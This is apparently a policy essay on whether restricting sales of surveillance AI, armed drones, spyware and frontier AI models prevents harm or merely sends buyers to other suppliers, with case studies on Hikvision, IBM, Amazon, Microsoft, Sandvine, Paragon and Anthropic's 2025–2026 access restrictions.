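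They think demand explains part of it, starting with demand inside China. Chinese police forces buy a lot of facial recognition, partly to suppress unrest, and their contracts give vendors access to government data for training their algorithms. In earlier research, members of the same team found that firms winning these contracts became more likely to export. Other authoritarian governments may want the products that vendors have already built for the Chinese police.

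Foreign demand follows a similar pattern. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI in years when they had more unrest. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was associated with an increase of about 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of a deal that year. Imports did not rise in the years before the unrest, and no such link appeared for other advanced Chinese goods or for surveillance AI from the United States. A government facing protests has a reason to buy whether or not Hikvision can sell to US agencies.

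The data cover announced deals, and the researchers know the value of only about 5% of them. US firms may also have kept some sales to autocracies quiet, although comparing China with exporters other than the United States gave very similar results. A study designed to detect redirection would check whether deals with autocracies rose faster after 2018 for the Chinese companies that the United States restricted than for those it did not. The published estimates combine all Chinese exporters, and the data end only two years after the listings.

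The third part of the test would be difficult even with better data. The 2018 law was meant to protect US agencies from espionage, while a camera system sold to an autocracy mainly endangers the people who live there, and these two harms can't be measured in a common unit. The harm to people living in autocracies may be serious. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported more Chinese surveillance AI than the median during periods of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that imported less. Those numbers are small, and a government that buys surveillance technology during protests may also be tightening its control in other ways.

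## Barred buyers find another supplier

In June 2020 IBM, Amazon and Microsoft each said they would stop or pause selling facial recognition to US police. Protests had spread across the country after Minneapolis police killed George Floyd, an unarmed Black man, and critics were accusing the companies of selling racially biased technology. Police departments could still buy facial recognition from many other companies, which already held most police contracts.

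### What the three companies promised

IBM went furthest, announcing a withdrawal rather than a pause and giving no date for reconsidering it. Its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to Congress opposing the use of any vendor's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. EFF, a digital rights group, took the letter to mean that IBM would end research, development and sales. But IBM limited its promise to "general purpose" facial recognition, and when AI Business asked whether it would still do custom work for governments and police, IBM did not reply.

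Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service, and hoped Congress would pass rules in the meantime. Amazon exempted organisations such as Thorn and Marinus Analytics, which help find trafficking victims and missing children. In May 2021 it extended the moratorium "until further notice", according to Courthouse News.

The moratorium is still in the service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but it covers only the face comparison feature, and only when police departments use it in criminal investigations. The original announcement did not contain that last limit. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* traced it through archived copies of the terms to 26 June 2020, 16 days after the announcement.

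It is also unclear whether "police departments" includes federal agencies. In January 2024 a Justice Department inventory revealed an FBI project that uses Rekognition to find images containing nudity, weapons or explosives. Amazon denied that this broke the moratorium, noting that much of what Rekognition does doesn't involve comparing faces. In the reply Computer Weekly published, Amazon did not say whether the moratorium applies to the FBI. Amazon's terms separately require "law enforcement agencies" to train their staff and disclose the practice if they use face comparison in criminal investigations. Those conditions would serve little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency.

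Amazon's moratorium does not cover armed forces. In November 2026 The Guardian reported, citing leaked documents and military sources, that the Israeli military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud in early 2024 to run facial recognition on images of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. Amazon responded that it cannot see what customers run on its cloud (凤凰网, 2026). If so, it would also struggle to tell whether police are searching for a missing person or a suspect, and its moratorium depends on that distinction.

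Microsoft probably gave up the least. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company was not selling facial recognition to US police departments and would not start until there was a national law grounded in human rights. Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct for its AI services bars facial recognition "by or for a state or local police department in the United States". That clause does not mention federal agencies. The only use the code specifically bars for police in other countries is real-time identification of people in public through mobile cameras, although all customers need Microsoft's approval to identify people by their faces.

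Congress has still not passed the national law that Amazon and Microsoft said they were waiting for. In September 2026, lawmakers were again proposing a moratorium on federal biometric surveillance (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

### Police were already buying from other companies

Clearview AI, NEC and Ayonix of Japan, Cognitec of Germany and iOmniscient of Australia all said they would keep selling to US police, according to CNN's *Tech companies are still helping police scan your face*. The research firm Gartner counted more than 80 vendors worldwide in 2019. Its analyst Nick Ingelbrecht told CNN that IBM, Amazon and Microsoft were "not very significant players" in the market. A researcher at Georgetown Law said companies most people had never heard of held most of the police contracts, according to Biometric Update's *U.S. law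 enforcement face biometrics market carries on despite splashy announcements*.

This evidence suggests there were few sales to displace. A police department that bought from NEC both before and after June 2020 did not switch suppliers. Some departments did use Rekognition, but it is unclear how many, and no published list shows what they bought afterwards.

Ingelbrecht also explained why the smaller vendors stayed. Facial recognition was their "bread and butter", whereas Amazon and Microsoft could give up police sales with little effect on their business. Voluntary restrictions will tend to follow this pattern, because the companies most willing to leave a market are often those that sell least in it. Their departure then causes little substitution and prevents little harm.

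A department that switched could have ended up with a better or worse system, depending on the new vendor. NEC's algorithm was among the most accurate in US government tests, and one version showed no detectable demographic bias. Amazon and IBM had never submitted theirs, so moving from Amazon's Rekognition to NEC might have reduced false matches. Good test results did not rule out serious mistakes, though. An NEC algorithm was one of two in the Michigan system behind what the ACLU called the first known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition.

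Moving to Clearview would have been a bigger change. Rekognition compares faces in images that the customer supplies, while Clearview came with its own database. A department that switched could then have identified people who had never been in a police database. iOmniscient raised a different concern, because it had sold to the police in Hong Kong. Its chief executive, Rustom Kanga, said those sales came before officers there began to act for Beijing.

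### What US government audits add

For *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Twenty owned or used facial recognition, and 15 used systems from outside the federal government. These figures mostly describe the period before the halts. Thirteen agencies did not fully know which outside systems their staff were using, according to Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* (2021). Staff at such an agency could switch suppliers without their managers noticing.

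GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) examined seven agencies' use of facial recognition between October 2019 and March 2022. The agencies used four outside services, from Clearview, IntelCenter, Marinus Analytics and Thorn, and ran at least 63,000 searches. None of the four services belonged to IBM, Amazon or Microsoft. But Marinus and Thorn are two of the three organisations that Amazon had exempted by name, so federal investigators may have kept using Rekognition indirectly.

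The 2023 audit also gives some evidence that these suppliers took little care. US Customs and Border Protection could not say how many searches its staff had run on IntelCenter and Marinus, because neither the agency nor the services had kept count. All seven agencies began using the services without requiring any training in facial recognition.

Neither audit establishes what happened after June 2020, because both cover federal agencies, while the halts mainly targeted local police. The 2023 search total also combines the months before and after the announcements. The evidence that the halts changed little is therefore mostly what vendors and analysts said at the time.

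City bans work differently because they bind the buyer, so a police force under one gains nothing by switching to NEC. Boston banned facial recognition around the same time, following San Francisco.

### Armed drones and the arrival of Chinese sellers

Large armed drones are a better test of substitution, because many governments wanted to buy them from the United States and it refused most of them. The United States belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, not including China, to limit the spread of missiles. The regime's rules also cover the largest drones, and members are supposed to deny exports of them by default.

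Only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had armed drones before 2011, according to *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2020). Another 18 countries obtained them between 2011 and 2019. Horowitz and colleagues found that 11 of the 18 bought from China, while the United States exported armed drones to just one country in the same period.

To explain this spread, the same researchers built a dataset of which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019, and tested whether security threats such as terrorism, or the type of government, made a difference (*Who's prone to drone?*, 2022). Up to 2010, democracies and non-democracies did not differ significantly in whether they pursued armed drones. From 2011, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute to China's entry into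 the export market.

This is good evidence that a new seller changed who got the weapons. It is weaker evidence about the effect of American refusals, which were in place both before and after 2011. A refusal sends a buyer to China only if the buyer would otherwise have bought from the United States, and some of the 11 buyers may never have asked to.

Jordan is a clear case of a barred buyer switching suppliers. It tried several times to buy American drones, was refused and then went to China, according to The Washington Times (2018). An Air & Space Forces Magazine article arguing for looser rules attributes the refusals to export policy and notes that Jordan displayed its Chinese-built aircraft at a defence exhibition in May 2018.

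It is harder to tell why other buyers chose Chinese drones. By the end of 2017, Pakistan accounted for 25% of Chinese drone sales, Egypt for 23% and Myanmar for 13%, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by The Washington Times. The United States had been reluctant to sell to any of the three. But Chinese drones were often far cheaper, so some of these governments might have chosen them even if Washington had been willing to sell.

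U.S. refusals explain later sales less well. Chinese drone sales peaked in 2014, and by 2021 Turkey was the world's largest supplier, according to CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank. The six countries that first acquired military drones in 2022 all bought the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. CNAS attributes this to the drone's performance in recent wars and Turkey's quick deliveries. By 2022, governments that the United States had refused could choose between other suppliers.

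Washington has since loosened its rules twice. The Trump administration reinterpreted the missile agreement to speed up drone exports in July 2020, after years of lobbying by manufacturers (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*), and again in September 2025 (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*). The first change did not stop Turkey from winning all six new buyers in 2022. Two years is a short time in arms sales, but it looks as though a rival that has built up production and a reputation will keep its customers after the restriction that helped it is gone.

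### How much a delay is worth

Even a buyer that finds a replacement usually goes without for a while. Suppose a government would have used an American drone for ten years but is refused, gets an equivalent Chinese one three years late, and uses it for the remaining seven. If each year of use does the same harm, the leakage rate is 0.7, and the refusal has prevented 30% of the harm.

A less careful supplier can cancel that gain. If each year with the Chinese drone is 20% more harmful because it comes with no conditions on use, the leakage rate rises to 0.84. The rate passes 1 when each year is about 43% more harmful. If the delay is only six months, it passes 1 when each year is just over 5% more harmful.

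So the time it takes to switch suppliers matters a lot, and it varies. A police department could have signed up with Clearview within days. Jordan's Chinese aircraft appeared only after years of US refusals, though it might have switched faster if it had given up on Washington sooner. A government that can no longer get Israeli spyware may need only the time it takes to negotiate with Intellexa.

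A restriction can also reduce harm if the replacement is worse at whatever makes the product dangerous. Jordan's repeated requests for American drones suggest that it considered them better, despite the price. But a worse product is not always safer, since a less accurate face search leads to more false matches and a less precise weapon may kill more bystanders.

### "If we don't sell, someone else will"

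Vendors have an interest in making this argument. General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper drones, lobbied Congress and the State Department in 2015 to reinterpret the export rules, according to POGO, a US watchdog group. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Aims to Expand Drone Sales* describes industry lobbyists warning that buyers would otherwise turn to China. They had a point, at least after 2011. CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* also concluded that US limits had not significantly slowed the spread of drones, because other countries were selling them.

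The argument that barred buyers will find another supplier holds only if a rival is willing to sell and has a comparable product ready. Local police in 2020 had dozens of such suppliers, but a government that wanted an armed drone in 2005 had almost none. Anyone who used the argument to justify a drone sale then would have been wrong for several years. It is also a mistake to count a rival's sale as equivalent if it comes later or involves a worse product.

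A better version of the argument is that the replacement supplier may be less responsible. Brad Smith used it when he announced Microsoft's position, warning against responsible companies that "cede this market to those that are not prepared to take a stand". CNAS similarly argues that a country that doesn't sell drones has less influence over how others use them. Losing that influence matters only if the careful vendor would have used it, and Israel's supervision of Pegasus did not prevent the abuses.

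Refusing to sell can also help create rival suppliers. CNAS (2024) says American adherence to the missile agreement gave rise to competition from China and Turkey, and E-International Relations' *Kill Empowerment* argues that the agreement supported China's entry into the market. If they are right, the harm the refusals caused elsewhere includes Chinese sales to governments that never asked for an American drone. It is hard to say how many of these sales to count, because China would presumably have built armed drones for its own forces anyway and then looked for customers.

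Selling may not keep rivals out either. An opinion piece in Common Dreams (2020) warned that looser American rules could encourage countries outside the agreement to sell more drones to less desirable buyers. A government that drops its own restrictions because others might sell also loses much of its standing to ask them not to.

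## When a restriction moves a vendor toward safer buyers

Sandvine, a Canadian company, makes equipment that lets internet providers see what kinds of traffic cross their networks and block some of it. In February 2024 the United States put Sandvine on the Entity List because Egypt was using its equipment for censorship and surveillance. NSO Group's chief executive had responded to a cash crisis by proposing sales to riskier governments, but Sandvine did the reverse. That September it said it had left 32 non-democratic countries and was leaving 24 more, and in October the United States removed it from the list.

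The Israeli firms KELA and Cyberbit also gave up offensive tools, but it is unclear whether any restriction led them to do so. The connection is much clearer at Sandvine.

### How Sandvine came to sell to governments

Sandvine's technology, deep packet inspection, examines data as it passes through a network. It can help a provider manage congestion or a government block a newspaper's website.

Sandvine originally dealt only with private companies, according to Bloomberg News. Francisco Partners, the investment firm that also owned NSO until 2019, bought Sandvine in 2017 and replaced its entire executive team. The company then began selling to governments with troubling human rights records, which one of the ousted executives called "a fundamental shift for the company". Its customers came to include the autocratic governments of Belarus, Egypt, Eritrea, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan.

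No government had barred Sandvine from selling to anyone when it moved toward riskier buyers. It did so because its new owners wanted the business, so a similar move by a restricted vendor does not by itself show that the restriction caused it.

### Eight months on the Entity List

The formal notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions of Entities, Revisions of Entries, and Removal of an Entity* (2024), gave one reason for the listing. Sandvine had supplied the Egyptian government with technology for "mass web-monitoring and censorship", which was used to block news and target political actors and human rights activists.

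The listing restricted only Sandvine's purchases of US goods, but it also drove away customers. Gallagher (2024), in *Human rights risks amplify financial fallout for surveillance tech firm Sandvine*, reported that some US customers refused even to communicate with the company because they feared trouble with their own government. Sandvine also had a stockpile of equipment in the United States that it could not export or install, and it struggled to build more without American components. People familiar with the company said it had laid off perhaps hundreds of staff and that its survival was in doubt. In August, Francisco Partners said it no longer owned Sandvine.

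A group of institutional investors took over Sandvine and appointed a new board. The company, now called AppLogic Networks, then published a plan to leave Egypt and every other country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2023 Democracy Index classed as non-democratic. It would stop serving Egyptian government customers by 31 March 2025, and its other Egyptian customers and those in the remaining countries by the end of that year. It also promised a committee to vet business decisions, checks for misuse in the countries where it stayed, and 1% of future profits for groups that protect internet freedom. The company admitted that its response to past reports of misuse had been insufficient.

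The US government removed Sandvine from the Entity List a month later. Officials can add a company by majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. Sandvine's law firm, Paul, Weiss, called the removal an "extremely rare step" in *Sandvine Removed from Commerce Department’s Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms*, though a firm describing its own success has reason to stress the difficulty.

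There is good evidence that the listing caused the change of direction. The upheaval began when the listing took effect, and the company says it settled its new commitments in consultation with the Commerce and State departments. The figure of 32 countries is weaker evidence because Sandvine did not name them or say when it left each one, so some of those exits may have come before the listing.

### What outsiders can confirm about the exit

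The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), gave the same figures of 32 and 24 and said officials would closely monitor the company, but it did not describe any independent check. Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) welcomed the reforms but objected that the US government was relying on promises made in a press release about a month earlier. The group wanted a probation period with public reporting, and relisting if the company failed to comply.

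Early in 2026, AppLogic Networks (2026) reported that Sandvine Corporation, which it describes as a distinct predecessor, had completed its exit from "over 20 non-democracies" on 31 December 2025. It again did not name the countries.

Eleven rights groups and news outlets told the company that February that this was not enough. Their letter, CPJ's *Addressing human rights abuses and attacks on press freedom* (2026), asked for documents proving that the company had left Egypt and for an account of any equipment still there. The groups also complained that AppLogic had delayed meetings with Egyptian organisations for months, then cancelled them at the last minute over vague concerns about staff safety.

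The letter noted that Egypt was still blocking at least 630 websites. This is a good reason to ask about leftover equipment, but it doesn't show that AppLogic broke its promise, since Egypt could be using another vendor's technology. The letter dates only one recent block, that of the news site Zawia3, which began on 20 February 2025, more than five weeks before the company was due to stop serving the Egyptian government.

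The groups had seen no sign of the promised 1% of profits. AppLogic said in its own update that it was still looking for an organisation to receive it. A later company release is titled *AppLogic Networks Aligns Profits with Its Purpose*, so the company may since have found one.

In November 2026 AppLogic became a full member of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a forum where companies, investors, academics and rights groups work on privacy and free expression. In *GNI Welcomes AppLogic Networks (ALN) as a Member to the Company Constituency* (2026), GNI praised the company for engaging openly during its year as an observer. Membership exposes AppLogic to questions from informed critics, but the announcement repeats the commitment to democracies without confirming the exit from Egypt.

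Outsiders can therefore confirm the new owners, the new leadership and the public commitment, but they mostly have to take the company's word for the exit itself. Even if the exit were complete, the leakage rate would be unknown, because Sandvine's former customers may have bought similar equipment elsewhere. Researchers can't easily check whether they did without a list of the countries.

### Paragon courted Washington from the start

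Paragon Solutions, an Israeli company founded in 2019, looks at first like another vendor that a restriction pushed toward safer buyers. According to Citizen Lab's *Paragon's Spyware* (2025), it sells spyware called Graphite, which reportedly gives access to a phone's messaging apps instead of complete control of the device.

Before approaching any customer, Paragon took advice from prominent Americans and raised money from US venture capital firms. The Financial Times' *Cyberweapon manufacturers plot to stay on the right side of US* dates Paragon's decision to the summer of 2019, more than two years before the US government blacklisted NSO. The blacklisting therefore cannot have prompted the decision, although the article says that Paragon had watched it happen. The hope of American sales is a likelier motive. Citizen Lab's *Virtue or Vice?* (2025) notes that the US Drug Enforcement Administration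 was reportedly using Paragon's Graphite by 2022.

Paragon also asked for a list of allied countries it could sell to without US objection. *Good News* (Uren, 2025) quotes a Financial Times passage in which people with knowledge of the matter put the number at 35, mostly in the EU. Most of these countries were probably also on Israel's shortened export list, so the tightening that hurt other Israeli vendors probably did Paragon little harm. The countries on Paragon's list are not public, so the overlap is a guess.

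### Abuse by a democratic customer

In January 2025 WhatsApp revealed that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 of its users. Citizen Lab confirmed that the targets in Italy included two journalists and two activists. Some of those targeted had criticised Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's government.

Paragon then ended its Italian contracts, reportedly because Italy had broken terms that forbade spying on journalists and civil society. Uren thinks this looks like a company trying to limit abuse, since it had vetted its clients and acted once it found a problem.

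Later reporting makes that reading harder to accept. *About Paragon spyware, Oxygen Forensics, and speaking in London* (Sandvik, 2026) relays WIRED's findings that Paragon has no technical way to detect when customers misuse Graphite or to cut off those that do. Paragon cancelled its contracts with Italy's domestic and foreign intelligence services instead of investigating. The company says Graphite stops working within about 12 hours without updates, which would let it cut off a customer it already distrusts, but it would still depend on someone else to discover the abuse.

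Sandvik doubts that ending a contract is always enough. She points to a Citizen Lab finding that Russia used a tool from another company, Cellebrite, to get into an activist's phone after Cellebrite had cancelled its contract.

Oversight that works for ordinary policing may work badly for secret surveillance, even in a country like Italy, whose courts and free press should make its government a safer buyer. Paganini (2026), in *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite*, reports that spyware victims in Europe face years of litigation and get few answers, because governments invoke national security. A vendor that screens customers only by whether they are democracies will miss this weakness.

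Paragon's American strategy also brought it a customer that many would call risky, the immigration agency ICE. Late in the Biden administration, the two signed a one-year contract, worth $2 million according to Wancore's *ICE signs $2 million contract with spyware maker Paragon Solutions*. The government soon froze the contract. About two months into the freeze, AE Industrial Partners, a Florida private equity firm, reportedly bought Paragon for $500 million. It quickly merged the company with REDLattice, a US offensive cyber business. Ibraaz's *A wider lens on information operations* notes that AE Industrial's operating partners include a former acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE.

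By July 2026 ICE had bought spyware, and the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee was demanding an explanation, according to CBS News' *Sen. Gary Peters wants ICE to explain why it bought spyware*. Washington approves customers based on American interests, so its approval offers little protection to people whom a US agency wants to watch.

### Do American investors make spyware vendors safer?

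Paragon's sale was part of a wider rise in American investment in spyware firms. In their 2025 update, Graham and colleagues at the Atlantic Council counted 31 US investors, followed by 26 from Israel and 12 from Italy. Their previous US count was 11 according to The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*, or 12 according to Uren. Some of the increase may reflect a better search, as with their count of entities overall.

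They argue that this money "effectively undermines" US efforts to constrain the market through sanctions, visa restrictions and the Entity List. In 2025, for example, the American firm Integrity Partners invested in Candiru, now called Saito Tech, even though it was on the Entity List. A listed vendor that can still raise American capital is under less pressure to change.

Uren, writing in Lawfare, a US publication on national security law, thinks the same money could give the US government some control over vendors. American owners can win government contracts if their company behaves well and lose most of their investment if the government sanctions it. He wants the government to tell investors in advance what it considers reckless, so that they restrain vendors before any abuse occurs. He concedes there is no convincing evidence that the Trump administration cares enough to do this.

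Sandvine began selling to abusive governments under an American owner, so US ownership did not restrain it for the first seven years. But once the US government acted, the owner was gone within six months, the sort of loss Uren expects to discipline investors. American investment seems to give Washington control only when officials are willing to hurt American investors, and Uren's proposal is weakest if they are not.

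Paragon will soon show whether a milder form of pressure, from disclosure and shareholders, works. *Controversial spyware firm Paragon to go public by end of year* (Smalley, 2026) reports that REDLattice plans to list on the Nasdaq around the end of 2026 and will then have to disclose more. Jen Roberts of the Atlantic Council told Smalley that shareholders could influence the company by voting or selling their shares, but that the move "isn't a good sign" for limiting the spread of spyware. The rights group Access Now has already approached investors, writing to four pension funds in September about their money in AE Industrial, according to *Beware of spyware* (Khan and Oribhabor, 2026).

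### What set Sandvine apart

Sandvine depended on the United States more than most restricted vendors do. It could not easily build its products without American parts, and it had American customers to lose. Hikvision had a stockpile of components and few American sales to lose.

Dependence alone could have made things worse, since a vendor that loses its respectable customers has less reason to refuse the others. Sandvine also had a chance of getting those customers back. The earlier invented example shows how much this matters. Vendor B had been refusing risky buyers and vendor C had been selling to them, and the restriction left both better off selling. Now suppose the regulator will lift the restriction for any vendor that gives up risky buyers:

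| Vendor | Yearly profit if it sells to risky buyers | If it refuses and the restriction stays | If it refuses and the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 9 |

*(Profits in millions of dollars.)*

Both vendors now do better by refusing, if they believe the offer and can wait. If the regulator takes a year to lift the restriction, C earns 1 instead of 6 in that year and 9 instead of 6 in each later year. By the end of the third year, it has earned a total of 19 instead of 18. Sandvine waited eight months. NSO has been on the list for five years, and a vendor that expects to wait that long has much less reason to turn down a sale.

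Vendor C has a reason to return to risky buyers once the restriction ends, because with no restriction in force it earned 10 by selling to them and 9 by refusing them. The threat of relisting removes that reason only if someone is checking whom it sells to. The need for such checks is the best argument for the probation period that Access Now proposed.

It was not very clear what Sandvine had to do to get off the list. A listed company can ask for removal under a formal procedure, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities, Revision of an Entry, and Removal of Entries* (2024) cites, but Access Now was still asking the government to publish its criteria. Sandvine worked out its terms in private, with help from a law firm whose team included national security specialists. A smaller vendor without such help might not know what to offer.

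The breadth of those terms also mattered. The listing named only Egypt, but leaving only Egypt would have freed staff and equipment for sales to other autocracies. Sandvine instead gave up all non-democratic countries, which ruled out the most obvious form of redirection. A company could still reach those countries through brokers and resellers, which Graham and colleagues describe as a gap in current policy. Access Now therefore wanted Sandvine to publish any agreements licensing its technology to other companies. It also wanted checks on democratic customers, which the Italian case suggests are needed.

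A vendor also needs money to survive while it gives up one set of customers and tries to win back another. Sandvine's new owners put in fresh capital in 2024, which presumably helped it do so. NSO's lenders, in a similar position, had pressed for risky sales. Owners will invest in this way only if they expect good conduct to be profitable. Paragon's owners have less evidence that it is, since Paragon and REDLattice's combined revenue rose 29% to $267 million in the year to June 2026, after the findings in Italy.

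## Where customers shut out of frontier AI go

In September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, stopped serving companies controlled from China, wherever they were based. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from its two newest models, and the public could not use either model for almost three weeks. Both restrictions shut customers out of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Rival developers offered replacements within hours of the first restriction and a day after the second, often at a much lower price.

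### Anthropic's ownership rule

AI developers had mostly restricted access by location, which blocks a user in Beijing but not the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company. Anthropic's new terms are based on ownership instead, and exclude any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from China or another country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* reports that the rule applies to every Claude model and extends to subsidiaries and joint ventures, so it cut off ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba along with their foreign divisions.

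Anthropic feared that these companies could use Claude to build products that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services". It put the revenue lost to the rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That figure roughly indicates how much demand had to go elsewhere, but it is a poor guide to the harm prevented. For example, a Chinese-owned retailer that used Claude to answer customers' emails would add to the lost revenue but pose little of the danger Anthropic had in mind.

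Within hours of the news, the Beijing developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, released a toolkit for moving from Claude to its own model, GLM-4.5. Zhipu promised compatibility with existing Claude workflows, three times the throughput of Claude's basic tier and a developer package at a fraction of Claude's price. It also gave new users 20 million free tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies bill usage. In 2024, after OpenAI restricted access for developers in China, Alibaba similarly gave free tokens to developers who switched to its Qwen-plus model.

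Switching AI models is much easier than switching spyware vendors. A company mostly has to send its requests to a different address and check that the answers are good enough. Zhipu made its offer on the first day, so it is plausible that customers switched. But free tokens are a form of advertising, and the offer alone is not evidence of how many customers accepted it or stayed once they had to pay.

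Some barred users probably didn't switch, because other people resold them access to Claude. Anthropic admits its ban is hard to enforce and began closing loopholes in early July 2026, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026). Resale is arguably worse than an open sale to the same customer, because Anthropic no longer knows who is using the model.

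### OpenAI and Google kept selling to Chinese-owned firms

Barred customers could also turn to Anthropic's American competitors. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they supplied advanced AI to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026). All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list of firms it accuses of ties to the Chinese military. Alibaba is challenging its listing in court.

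The sales were legal. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026) explains that US export controls apply to particular organisations and places, and Singapore is not restricted. Being on the 1260H list does not by itself stop a company from buying AI services.

The reports do not date the first of these sales, so they do not show whether Anthropic's rule led to them. The subsidiaries may have been using OpenAI's or Google's models before September 2025, perhaps alongside Claude. If so, Anthropic's rule could have increased the sales but did not start them.

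If a subsidiary did move from Claude to OpenAI, the rule achieved little in its case. The subsidiary would still have much the same capability, from a supplier that also watches for misuse, so the leakage rate would be close to 1. OpenAI says it blocks access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards, because "we don't think nationality alone should decide access". Google relies on terms of use that forbid distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a more capable one, and concedes that geographic limits are easy to get around.

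In June 2026, OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, which means training another model on its models' answers, and it told the US government, InternetUA reports. Unlike most customers, Alibaba develops its own AI models, so if it did train them on OpenAI's answers, a single sale could improve a product that many other barred customers use.

Anthropic's rule binds only Anthropic, just as the Clearview settlement bound only Clearview, so competitors can take the business. A government rule that covered every US developer would remove the American substitutes but leave the Chinese ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, told the Financial Times that export controls would be the most effective way to stay ahead of China. How well the controls would work depends partly on how good the Chinese substitutes are.

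### A ban on foreigners that shut out everyone

Anthropic received the government order on 12 June 2026, three days after it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, and this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards, was for selected organisations.

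Anthropic, already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon, disagreed with the order but complied. It could not establish its users' nationalities in the time allowed, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026). On 26 June the government let it provide Mythos 5 to more than a hundred companies and some government agencies, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Fable 5 stayed unavailable. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July.

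A vendor can look up who owns a company, at least in countries with decent registers, but it usually can't tell the nationality of someone typing a question. When a vendor can't tell which customers a restriction covers, it may have to cut off every customer to be sure of complying. Americans the government didn't want to restrict then have the same reason as foreigners to look for another model.

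Foreign organisations that defend computer networks probably lost the most. Mythos models are unusually good at finding software flaws, which helps defenders fix the flaws and attackers exploit them. After weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, but the EU lost it days later. OpenAI was about to release the nearest American alternative, its GPT-5.6 models, to only "a small group of trusted partners" at first, reportedly at the government's request.

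The order may have prevented little harm. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the jailbreak uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities, and found that other public models could discover them without a jailbreak. Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, names OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one of those models. If Anthropic is right, anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 in this way already had a substitute. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and one demonstration doesn't show everything the jailbreak could have done.

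### Did customers leave over the suspension?

Zhipu launched a new flagship model, GLM-5.2, the day after Anthropic switched off Fable 5. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, called the US restrictions "deeply regrettable" and pointed out that anyone could use his model freely. Shen (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that businesses and developers around the world were reconsidering their dependence on American technology. Zhipu's share price rose, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said the rally showed that the market "immediately understood the opening that Anthropic just created".

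A share price reflects what investors expect, and there are reasons to doubt that many customers moved. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too little time for most companies to build anything that depended on it. The order also did not restrict Anthropic's other models, so a customer that lost Fable 5 on 12 June could go back to the Claude model it had been using on 8 June.

The best public usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use models from dozens of companies through one account. On 20 June, eight days into the suspension, Anthropic was still the only US company in OpenRouter's top five by tokens processed, according to The News International's *Chinese AI models overtake ChatGPT, Google’s Gemini in global usage* (2026). The ranking may include some days from before the suspension, but it shows no sign of a mass departure.

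Chinese models had also overtaken American ones on OpenRouter before the order. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the week ending 22 November was the 30th in a row in which Chinese models led the platform, so the streak began in the week ending 3 May, nearly six weeks before the government acted. By April, Chinese models handled more than 45% of OpenRouter's tokens, up from less than 2% in October 2024, according to the think tank ORF Middle East.

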